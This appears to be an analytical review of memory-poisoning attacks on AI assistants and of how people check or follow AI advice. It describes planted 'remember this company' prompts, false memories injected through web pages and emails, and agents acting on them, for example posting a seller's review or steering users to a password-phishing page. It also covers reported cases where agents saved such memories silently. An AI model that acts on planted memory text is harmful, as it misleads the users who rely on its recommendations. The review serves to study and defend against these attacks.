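To influence an assistant's advice, a page promoting a sleep supplement normally has to appear in the search results each time someone asks about sleep. But many assistants now keep notes between conversations, and a page that gets a sentence into those notes may only have to be read once. The sentence can then influence later recommendations, even when the assistant reads no other page that mentions the product.

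### How an assistant remembers

A language model has no record of earlier conversations unless other software supplies one. In *MemoryDojo*, a test of memory systems, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) describe assistant memory as a repeating cycle:

notes supplied(t) = search(memory(t−1), request(t))

memory(t) = update(memory(t−1), session(t))

Before each session, the assistant searches its memory for notes that fit the user's request and adds them to the prompt. After the session, it updates its memory with whatever seems worth keeping, such as that the user is vegetarian. The session includes every web page and email the assistant read, so the assistant can save a stranger's text as a note about the user.

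Products differ in how they write and recall these notes. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assistants that decide what to save from those that leave the decision to a separate program. It describes ChatGPT as putting every stored memory in the prompt, while Mem0, a widely used memory program, picks the notes that most resemble the question.

An advising agent can save a planted preference to its memory without write access to any outside system, so it can still count as read-only under most of the published tiers. Saving the preference also breaks Biba's rule that a summary should be no more trusted than its source. Once the assistant saves a seller's claim from a web page as a preference, the claim looks like something the user asked for rather than a stranger's opinion.

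### Buttons that ask an assistant to remember a company

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant such preferences through links. Most major assistants accepted web addresses that contained a prompt. A company could put a "Summarize with AI" button on its blog that opened the reader's assistant with a prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. One financial blog instructed the assistant to remember it as "the go-to source for Crypto and Finance related topics".

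Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Several prompts concerned health or finance, and the most aggressive added whole passages of marketing copy to the assistant's memory. Free tools that generate the buttons advertise them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs".

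These figures are counts of attempts. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or whether anyone decided differently because of it. It said only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Its story of a finance chief who signs a multi-year contract because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. The true number of companies using the buttons could be much higher, since the researchers counted only links that appeared in email.

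Microsoft says it has added protections to its Copilot assistant, including filters for known attack patterns, separation of the user's instructions from outside content, and controls for viewing saved memories. It says that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported, but it published no success rates from before and after the changes. Separating instructions from outside content is also difficult here, because the text from the company planting the preference arrives in the box where the user normally types.

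Casey Markee, a consultant to food bloggers, defends most of these buttons in Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*. Markee compares them to bookmarks because readers can see the prompt and choose whether to run it, and the saved note affects only their own assistant. Markee also says there is no evidence that the buttons improve a site's search rankings or its citations in AI answers at scale. On one food blog, readers used the buttons 5,416 times to ask about ingredient substitutions and 745 times for summaries.

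Markee and Microsoft disagree about what counts as consent. Markee recommends a prompt that asks the assistant to summarize a cod recipe and then associate the site with expertise in such recipes "for future reference". Microsoft's suggested search for suspicious links would flag that prompt because it contains the word "future". The label on the button a reader clicks seems a better test of consent than the wording of the prompt, because it shows whether the reader asked for a lasting note ("Remember this site") or only a summary ("Summarize with AI").

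### From a saved note to a later answer

Pulipaka and colleagues tested what happens after an assistant reads a document that someone has altered to plant a false memory, such as that the user prefers a particular brand of drink. The document influences a later answer only if three things happen:

P(used later) = P(saved) × P(recalled | saved) × P(used | recalled)

The researchers measured each factor separately. They tested saving with 500 pairs, each made up of a document and a false memory about the user's preferences, beliefs or similar matters. They tested 200 of these memories in later conversations where the document was no longer present. In half of those conversations, the user asked about something related to the false memory, and the table gives the results for that half.

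| Model | Saved the false memory | Recalled it | Used it once recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 94% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 91% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 95% | 85% |

Multiplying the three rates for GPT-5.5 gives a combined estimate of about 50% (0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54). The researchers' own combined estimates range from 41.0% to 73.9% across the models. When the question was unrelated to the false memory, the combined rate was at most 1%.

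A planted preference therefore affects many later answers, but mostly on its own subject. Once GPT-5.5 has saved one, a user who asks ten related questions like those in the test can expect about five steered answers, assuming the note stays in memory. A user who asks a hundred unrelated questions might get none. A broad note, such as one that lists a website as a trusted source, could be relevant to more questions than a preference for a drink.

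The saving rates are for planted text that the researchers had refined through repeated trials. A simpler attack, which hid the false memory in a made-up user review, succeeded only 4.2% of the time on GPT-5.5 and never on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 79.0% of the time on DeepSeek V4-Pro. The refined text also succeeded less often when a separate program decided what to save, with its rate falling to 75.0% for GPT-5.5 and 13.6% for Claude.

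The attack also works on live products. The researchers tried 25 attacks each on the public websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory 24 times, and Kimi saved it 22 times. The researchers had picked attacks that worked in the laboratory, so these counts are not typical success rates.

*MEMORY Wins All* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested product recommendations using 50 pairs of competing brands. GPT-5.5 favoured the attacker's brand 98% of the time when its memory contained planted comments, compared with 39% when its memory was clean. The comments could influence a recommendation even if they came from a thread about a different subject.

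However, this attack required the user to install a malicious add-on that controlled which comments the agent saved. Without the add-on's key parts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash favoured the attacker's brand 22% of the time, compared with 27% with a clean memory. The experiment is strong evidence that saved comments can steer a recommendation, but not that forum comments will get into memory without such an add-on.

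A model's own knowledge gives some protection, as it did against fake brands in search results. When Seo and colleagues planted support for well-known conspiracy theories, the model agreed with the theories 28% of the time. It agreed 63% of the time after the researchers replaced the recognizable names with invented ones.

Planted text doesn't have to mention the user or give the assistant an instruction. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) gives the example of a network guide stating that re-entering a password on a certain website is standard procedure for staying connected to Wi-Fi. The agent saves this as the network's policy. If the user later asks why the Wi-Fi has stopped working, a read-only agent could send them to the attacker's website to enter their password.

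### How planted text survives and spreads

Yang and colleagues followed planted text over longer periods using MemoryDojo, a set of 155 task sequences in which an agent does office, travel, banking and messaging jobs one session at a time. They added an attacker's instruction to only one tool result, usually in the first session, so any effect on later sessions had to come through the agent's memory.

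They compared five open-source memory systems, all using the model GPT-5.6-Luna. The table covers the 93 sequences that stay within one kind of work. Another model had repeatedly revised the "tuned" text to suit the memory system.

| Memory system | Later tasks in which the planted text came back | Later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted | The same, with tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|
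| A-MEM | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

The same model was up to five times as vulnerable with one memory system as with another. Graphiti nearly always stored the planted text, but its searches return short facts about how things are related, and in one case the researchers examined, those facts left out the instruction. A-MEM searches fuller notes on each session, so it was more likely to return the instruction.

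Planted text can return in two ways. The system may retrieve the original note, which Yang and colleagues call persistence. Or the agent may follow the note, save a record of what it did, and retrieve that record later, which they call propagation. With tuned text, these records appeared in 37–63% of the sessions where planted content came back, depending on the memory system, and deleting the original note would not have removed them. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching notes can make the attacker's instruction look like an established practice.

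The effect usually weakened as ordinary notes accumulated. In 31 sequences that mixed all four kinds of work, the researchers first filled the memory with about 48 harmless conversations. The agent then did what the attacker wanted in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and every system was less vulnerable than when the same sequences ran without those conversations. With Letta, the attack stopped working. But even with low rates per task, the attack succeeded at least once in 45.2% of runs with Memora.

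Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*, used about 280 pairs of tasks to test whether text from one website could affect an agent's behaviour on another. In one example, an agent shopping for a game controller cover sees an instruction planted by a seller and later, while researching games on Reddit, posts a favourable review of the seller's product.

For their main results, the researchers inserted the planted text into the agent's record of the first task themselves, so the rates measure only what happened afterwards. GPT-5-mini carried out the attacker's action in 3.6% of cases when the second website worked normally. This rose to 32.5% when the researchers made the site drop clicks and scramble typed text, and the planted instruction offered a way around these faults. GPT-5.2 carried out the action in 22.3% of cases even on a working site when the instruction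 was disguised as an urgent system notice.

Both studies measured actions rather than advice, so their rates do not directly measure how often an agent's recommendations would be steered. Read-only access should prevent many of those actions. But in the tests by Zou and colleagues, the agent only had to open a web address that added a product to the basket or posted a review. If a real website accepted changes that way, an agent that could only open pages might make them too.

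### Finding and deleting a planted note

A note in memory makes bad advice harder to trace. The page that planted the note may be weeks old, and every source the assistant cites in its answer may be genuine. ChatGPT users could not see which memories had influenced an answer until OpenAI added this information to all its consumer plans on May 5, 2026, according to UD's company blog post *The Hidden Memory Problem in Every ChatGPT Conversation* (2026). A user who gets an odd recommendation can now check whether a saved preference contributed, but may not be able to tell which web page the preference came from.

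Users can also delete saved memories. Copilot's settings list them and let the user remove them one at a time or turn memory off. ChatGPT keeps saved memories until the user deletes them, even if the user turns memory off. Deleting the conversation that produced a memory may not be enough either. OpenAI tells users to remove the information everywhere it appears, which can include saved memories, archived chats, files and connected apps. ChatGPT also shows a summary of what it remembers, but according to a guide by AI Toolbox, the summary may leave out details that the assistant can still use.

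These controls only help people who have a reason to look. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that personal agents usually hide their tool activity, often work in the background, and build up more notes than anyone could easily review. The researchers sent agents a single malicious email in each of 56 test cases. An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, gave no sign of it in its reply, and later acted on it. Attacks succeeded in 87.5% of cases for OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% for an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. No real users took part, so the test did not measure how many people would have checked the memory and found the note.

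Improvements in memory could make planted preferences more effective. Windows Report cites OpenAI figures showing that ChatGPT's adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. This helps when users set the preferences themselves, but an assistant that cannot recognize a planted preference may also follow it more reliably.

A user who suspects a planted note can ask the same question in a chat that doesn't use memory. According to AI Toolbox, a temporary chat in ChatGPT can still use existing memories unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before the first message. If the recommendation changes, memory may be the cause, but answers also vary by chance, and a genuine preference stored in memory could also change the recommendation.

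## Whether people check and follow an assistant's advice

The low risk rating for read-only agents depends on users screening the advice they get. A planted page or a false memory may lead an agent to recommend a sleep supplement, but a user who ignores the recommendation is not harmed by it. This protection depends on how often people check advice and whether they reject bad advice more often than good.

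In the formula for P(loss), this step is P(acted on | endorsed). It counts only people who would not have made the same choice anyway, and their share is known as uptake:

uptake = P(chosen | recommended) − P(chosen | not recommended)

If 30% of users buy a supplement that an agent recommends, and 10% would have bought it regardless, the uptake is 20 percentage points.

### People who see a skewed ranking themselves

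Researchers were testing whether the order of search results could change people's minds long before AI agents read the results for them. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reported five experiments in two countries. Rankings that favoured one candidate shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) reported three experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries, in which a repeat of the earlier test produced a shift of 39.0%.

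Choosing a candidate is unlike choosing a product, so it matters whether the effect extends beyond elections. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, tested three other subjects: whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is useful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay. They recruited 1,137 US residents, most of them through an online marketplace for small tasks, and screened out anyone with strong opinions on the subject. Participants read a short paragraph for each side, gave their view, spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine, and then gave their view again.

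In the experiment on artificial intelligence, the search engine offered everyone the same 30 real web pages. One group saw the pages most favourable to the technology first, another saw the reverse order, and a control group saw the two sides alternate. Epstein and Li measured the effect as a relative increase:

manipulation power = (number favouring the promoted side after − number before) / number before

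The results were 25.0% for artificial intelligence, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for the question about being gay. These percentages sound larger than the changes they describe. In the artificial intelligence experiment, 25.0% was a rise from 124 to 155 people on the promoted side, out of 246, or from 50% to 63%. The skewed order came with a net change of about one person in eight.

Comparing the same people's views before and after also mixes the effect of the order of the results with the effect of reading about the subject. In the fracking experiment, participants placed themselves on a scale from −5 (against) to 5 (in favour). The control group, which saw balanced results, moved 0.73 points against fracking. The group that saw favourable pages first moved 0.70 points in favour, and the group that saw critical pages first moved 1.76 points against. Subtracting the control group's movement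 gives an order effect of about 1.4 points in favour for the first group and 1.0 against for the second.

Noticing the bias may not protect people. In the experiment on artificial intelligence, 38.2% of those who saw skewed results noticed something wrong. Epstein and Li cite one of the 2015 experiments with more than 2,000 people, in which only 8.6% recognized the bias, and those people shifted further than the rest.

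These results warrant caution. Epstein led all of this work, so the replications are not independent of the original. The experiments on artificial intelligence and fracking used participants recruited in March 2016, eight years before publication. Participants started with no strong views and gave their opinions straight after searching, so the effect may fade. The researchers also sorted every result by which side it favoured, whereas someone who plants a page about a supplement usually controls only one result.

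Ziems, Held and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval*, provide evidence from a separate group. They developed a score for how one-sided an order is, from 0 for the most balanced order of a set of documents to 1 for the most one-sided. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from −3 to 3, saw up to ten search results in either the most or the least one-sided order, and rated it again. The researchers then fitted this equation:

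opinion after = β₀ + β₁ × opinion before + β₂ × bias + error

The bias term is the score with a plus or minus sign for the side it favours, so β₂ measures how far a skewed order of results moves people. Across all 225 trials with real web pages, β₂ was 0.14, which was not statistically significant. In the 99 trials where the participant opened at least one result, it was 0.39, which was significant. When the documents were AI-written, participants opened a result in only 19 of 200 trials, and the order had no significant effect.

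Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more willing to change their minds. But a skewed ranking may also influence people mainly by determining what they read. If so, people who open nothing have some protection, which an agent removes by reading the results for everyone who asks. A planted claim can then reach users who would never have opened the page themselves.

### How often people open the sources

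An agent's citations let users check its advice, but people rarely open them. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* describes the browsing of 900 US adults who let an app record it. In March 2025 they made 68,879 distinct Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. Of these summaries, 88% cited three or more sources, but users clicked a link in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

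They also clicked on ordinary results less often, doing so in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

These differences may not be entirely due to the summaries. Google produced a summary for 53% of searches of ten or more words but only 8% of searches of one or two words, so pages with and without summaries answered different kinds of questions. People also have little reason to check some answers, such as when a film came out, and Pew did not separate such searches from questions about medicines or money. The 1% click rate therefore covers all kinds of searches, and people facing an expensive decision may check more.

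Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to use nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and to judge how accurate the answers were. This task gave the students a direct reason to check the answers, though the researchers did not mention the references. On every system, students pointed at references or clicked on them less than 25% of the time. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for pointing and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references.

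Twelve students at one university are too few to estimate rates precisely, and their questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, had no consequences for them. But even though their whole task was to judge accuracy, they mostly did it by reading the answer. This is a poor way to detect a planted claim, because the agent may word a false claim as fluently as a true one.

### People who are free to check

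Counting clicks on citations misses people who check in other ways. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded every page that participants opened while answering six multiple-choice questions. Each question page displayed a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for three. A button beside the answer opened a Google search, and participants could also use any other source. They received a small bonus for accuracy.

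Of 199 participants, 82 opened at least one ordinary web page for each of the six questions, and 63 opened none, with AI tools counted separately. Whether someone checked depended much more on the person than on the question. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference. Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. One wrote that after using ChatGPT all day, "I kind of blindly trust it".

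This is far more checking than Pew recorded, and the setting probably explains much of it. Participants had a search button in front of them, a reward for being right and a browser extension that they knew was recording their visits. Most people who started the survey left when they learned that they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may be unusual. But links supplied by the chatbot made up only about 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened, which matches the other studies. People who checked almost always ran their own search.

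Participants' searches did not clearly improve their accuracy. Those who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. Those who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, but individual participants did no better on the questions where they used these tools more. People who consult other AI tools may therefore be more accurate for reasons unrelated to the answers those tools give.

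Searching may have helped so little because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which web sources conflict. For example, they asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer is a tigress from Champawat, but the chatbot's wrong answer, the mosquito, is easy to find online. A user checking advice influenced by a planted page could face a similar problem. If the page ranks well enough for the agent to find it, the user's search may return it too, and the user may take it as independent confirmation.

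The participants' other defences did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones either. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer, whether it was right or wrong. Participants were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they felt familiar with the topic or if their chatbot had a warm style, with emojis and phrases like "Amazing question!", although very few mentioned its tone when explaining their decisions.

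### An assistant with something to sell

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured what people chose. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books in the United States to pick one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, and told them that they would receive it. (The researchers later found that they could not deliver the books and paid participants the price instead.)

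The software internally labelled a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Each participant used one of five versions of the shop, with about 400 people per version. In the four versions with chat, each participant talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The choice of model made no significant difference.

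| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
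| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Listing sponsored books first had little effect on its own. People using the search engine chose sponsored books 22.4% of the time, which is not significantly above the 20% expected by chance. With the neutral chatbot, the rate was 26.8%, which is above chance but not significantly above the search engine's rate. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, the rate was 41.2 points above chance.

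The models steered people toward sponsored books largely by making the other books sound worse. They added caveats to these books and described them briefly and flatly, while their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. These two habits predicted a sponsored choice more strongly than any way they praised the sponsored books. The models rarely made things up. They chose their own tactics in each conversation, so these habits may not have caused people's choices.

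Labels had at most a small effect. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, but Salvi and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of about ten points, so it cannot rule out a smaller benefit. They also ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one. Some models presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Few people noticed that the chatbot was steering them, and their main difficulty was becoming suspicious at all. The detection score is the share of books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scores zero. With the openly persuasive chatbot, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it had promoted (80.1%).

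After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbot had created genuine conviction. But the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, and in every version most people took the dollar. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a chatbot can steer a choice people care little about, and weaker evidence about choices that matter to them.

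The researchers then revealed the purpose of the study and which books were sponsored, and let participants decide again. In the three persuasion versions, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, equivalent to between an eighth and a sixth of those who had kept it. Most people kept their choice even after learning that someone had steered them toward it. They may have liked the book, since the sponsored books were chosen at random and were no worse than the others. That explanation would not apply to a planted supplement that does not work.

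### Why a poisoned page differs from a sales instruction

In these experiments, the shop's operator told the model to persuade people. A poisoned page normally gives an agent false or one-sided evidence, not a goal of persuading, and the agent still tries to give the user good advice. The 61.2% figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how often people would follow a recommendation based on a planted page.

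The neutral chatbot's 26.8% is also a poor substitute, because that chatbot showed the sponsored book first but did not recommend it over the others, whereas an agent that endorses a planted product does. In Luo and Chen's fake-brand test, models also added praise that appeared on none of the altered pages, although no one had told them to sell. The resulting advice could be more persuasive than a neutral list.

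On the other hand, an agent without a sales goal has no reason to criticize the alternatives, the behavior most closely linked to success in the book experiment. It might still do so if the planted text criticizes competitors. Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger.

Labels also require someone to know about the promotion. A shop can label the books it has sponsored, but the operator of a poisoned agent usually doesn't know about the page that poisoned it.

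### When people learn whether the advice was right

Users might learn from experience which assistants to trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, rated their confidence, and then discussed five of the questions with an advisor. The researchers told the advisor which answer to defend. In the first four discussions, the advisor was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

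In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the advisor changed the minds of 95% of participants if it had been right every time before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 students received no feedback, and the advisor's record made little difference, with corresponding figures of 90%, 88% and 89%.

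In both earlier experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had felt unsure about, which made persuasion easier. In the third experiment, with 420 students, it was the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The advisor always argued for the wrong answer. Some participants talked with the advisor, while others saw only a one-line hint that named an answer. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer.

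| Advisor's record on the first four questions | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Of these people, 48% gave up a correct answer they had been nearly certain of to follow an advisor that had been wrong every time. The figure for the advisor that had always been right was 38%, but the difference is not statistically significant. The experiment shows that participants without feedback could not tell good advisors from bad ones, not that bad advisors are more persuasive.

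Some people would have switched answers by chance. Jones and colleagues estimate this from the participant's original confidence c, where 1 means certain and 0 means guessing:

P(switch by chance) = (1 − c) / 2

The average for the third experiment is about 3%, so the always-wrong advisor's effect without feedback was about 45 points. In the second experiment, average confidence was 23%, which gives a chance rate of about 38%, so the always-wrong advisor's 89% was about 51 points above chance. Much of the large gap between the two raw figures comes from how unsure the participants were to begin with.

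The conversations persuaded 42% of people overall, compared with 17% for the hints. In the book experiment, arguing for a product also had a large effect, while placing it first had little. An advising agent normally gives reasons, and these can come from a planted page.

### How a good record can help an attacker

Feedback protects people from an assistant that is usually wrong, but a planted page rarely makes an assistant wrong that often. In tests of poisoned document collections, planted text changed the answers to the questions it targeted but not to others. A user might get sound advice on kettles, restaurants and train tickets, and then a recommendation for a sleep supplement that was influenced by a planted page.

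The closest match in the third experiment is the advisor that was right four times and then wrong. With feedback, 67% of participants gave up a correct answer on its advice, compared with 38% without feedback. Each figure rests on roughly 50 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the direction makes sense because feedback had shown participants that the advisor was right four times, which gave them good reason to believe it the next time. Feedback on ordinary questions can therefore make people more vulnerable to a rare planted answer.

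In real life, whether feedback is clear and comes in time to help depends on the question. Someone who follows a restaurant recommendation knows by the end of the evening whether the food was good. The effect of taking a supplement for a month is harder to judge, because sleep can improve or worsen for many other reasons. If an agent gives a user a fraudster's bank details, the feedback is clear but comes after the user has sent the money.

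People also start with a lot of trust in an AI advisor. In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants. When the advisor disagreed with a participant on the first question, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of people and the human advisors persuaded 50%. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of advisor they had, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 recognized it as an AI. A good early record made GPT-5 more persuasive later, but did not significantly help the human advisors.

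Participants sometimes followed an advisor they doubted. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong advisor's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% still accepted its last answer. They also could not tell whether it was making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead them. A user who catches an agent repeating a planted claim may likewise mistake it for an ordinary error and keep asking the agent similar questions.

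### Whether people reject bad advice more than good

If people rejected good and bad advice equally often, they would reduce losses only by making the agent less useful. Jones and colleagues pooled the questions on which the advisor's record could not distort the comparison, and found that participants were only somewhat selective. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 71% of the time if it was wrong.

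Most of that selectivity came from people who already felt sure of their answer. A true argument was only about one point more likely to succeed than a false one when a participant had 50% confidence, compared with about 17 points at 90% confidence. Yet 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who ask an agent which supplement to buy are usually closer to the unsure end of this range, where true arguments have little advantage over false ones.

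Participants who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability were more accurate at the start but no better at resisting persuasion. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking resisted slightly better.

Several features of these experiments probably made people easier to persuade than they would be in daily life. Participants in the first three were undergraduates at one university, and nobody earned anything for accuracy. Jones and colleagues told participants not to use outside sources and excluded those who admitted doing so. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books online. The high rates in both studies therefore come from people who could judge the advice only by thinking about it. Participants in the study by Yazan and colleagues could check the advice, and many did, but the extra pages did not make them more accurate.

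### Poisoned pages and real choices

No experiment described here measured what people decided after an agent retrieved a planted page. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people respond to AI advice that may be wrong, and none of them measured this. The errors in those studies came from the models themselves, from wrong answers that researchers had prepared, or from false statements that researchers had inserted into a response.

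In the fake-brand test, three altered pages led models to recommend an invented brand 42.7% of the time. If people responded to that recommendation as they did to the neutral chatbot in the book experiment, about 3% would choose the fake brand because of the attack (0.427 × 0.068). If they responded as they did to the persuasive chatbot, about 18% would (0.427 × 0.412). Neither figure is a forecast, because people may choose supplements differently from books and the agent's wording would differ from the chatbots'. The sixfold gap comes entirely from not knowing how people respond to a poisoned recommendation.

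Multiplying the two rates also assumes that all successful attacks produce equally persuasive answers. Chen and colleagues counted as a success an answer that advised trying a product after consulting a doctor, but few people may buy the product on that advice. Other answers may convince nearly everyone because the agent has added its own arguments. An attack that often fools agents could therefore still produce recommendations that people ignore.

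Blanchard and colleagues separate three things that researchers often treat as one: doubting an answer, checking it, and relying on it. Nearly all of the 18 studies measured reliance, but few measured doubt directly. Without a measure of doubt, it is often unclear whether people who avoided a bad recommendation suspected an error, looked it up, or preferred something else. Satisfaction ratings can't replace these measures. In an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, people choosing a car enjoyed using an AI search tool more than ordinary search, even when their decisions were less accurate.

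The review also found no study that compared low-stakes and high-stakes topics using the same design. People may well check advice about a heart medicine more carefully than advice about a kettle, but researchers have assumed this without testing it.

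## Harm recorded in deployed products

Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from journalists, security companies and people who lost money. A recorded case can include a manipulated answer, a person who acted on it, and a measured loss, but the best-known cases include only the manipulated answer. In many cases with victims, it is unclear whether an AI answer or an ordinary search result misled them.

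### Journalists who fooled live chatbots

On March 15, 2026, the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) used its annual consumer-rights programme to expose companies that sell dishonest generative engine optimization (GEO). Reporters had invented a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, and according to China Daily they claimed that it had quantum-entanglement sensors and could measure blood glucose without breaking the skin. China Media Project (2026) reports that, at CCTV's request, an industry insider used the Liqing GEO Optimization System, a program sold openly on a Chinese shopping site, to publish AI-written reviews by fictional customers and praise from nonexistent experts. Within hours, a popular chatbot was recommending the wristband.

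TechRepublic's *China Probe* adds that the reporters asked two chatbots, which the broadcast did not name, to recommend smart health bracelets, and both ranked the Apollo-9 among their top choices. The reporters did not mention the product in their request, and Guerra and colleagues had left this kind of broad question out of their live tests. CCTV's test is therefore useful evidence that planted text can reach someone who asks only about a type of product. But two successes chosen for a television programme are not enough to estimate a success rate.

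The Apollo-9 wristband was not for sale, so nobody lost money on it. Lv reports in *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* that, according to CCTV, some GEO firms had also been mass-producing false information to interfere with AI models. If so, real shoppers probably received answers influenced by that information, but the wristband test cannot show how many of them bought something or what it cost them.

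Zhang's *Chinese Watchdogs Vow to Crack Down on Consumer Rights Breaches* (2026) reports that by the day after the broadcast, China's market regulator had promised investigations and said it had begun enforcement. The promise covered everything in the programme, including food safety violations, so it was not a finding about GEO. GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, a note by advertising lawyers, treats the broadcast as a sign of new attention from regulators.

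Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, ran a simpler test in February 2026. He wrote an article on his own website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, made up a contest in South Dakota, and ranked himself first. Germain says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google repeated the claim within 24 hours. He had also invented some traffic police officers who were good at hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for them during the interview, Google's AI summary named two.

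These subjects were easy targets. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, so Germain's page had hardly any competition. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later tried to take the title with her own article and failed. Germain thinks his claim had an advantage because other pages had repeated it, including his BBC article, which said it was false. If he is right, an article that debunks a planted claim can lead an AI tool to treat the claim as better supported.

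No one acted on the hot dog claim either. Germain says he also found companies manipulating answers about health and money. In one example, an AI tool's review of a medical product drew on a fake study that a company had put online. Such answers could harm people, but Germain did not identify anyone who had been harmed. Google and OpenAI told him they knew about the problem and were working on it.

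### Fake login pages and risky shops

Two companies have measured how often AI tools send people to harmful websites that already exist. Netcraft is a security company that fights phishing, the practice of imitating a trusted organization to steal passwords or money. Podqi sells brands a service that finds counterfeits and impersonators and automates action against them, according to Comcast's *Inside the AI Engine Taking on the Global Infringement Explosion*. Both companies benefit if brands worry about this problem.

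| | Netcraft's test | Podqi's test |
|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Tools | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity |
| Subject of the questions | Login pages of large banks and retailers | Where to buy 151 brands, including regional shops |
| Answers collected | 2,905 | 6,795 |
| What counted as harmful | Malicious links | Impersonators, sellers of suspected counterfeits, abandoned web addresses |
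| Answers containing one | 1.7% | About 9% |

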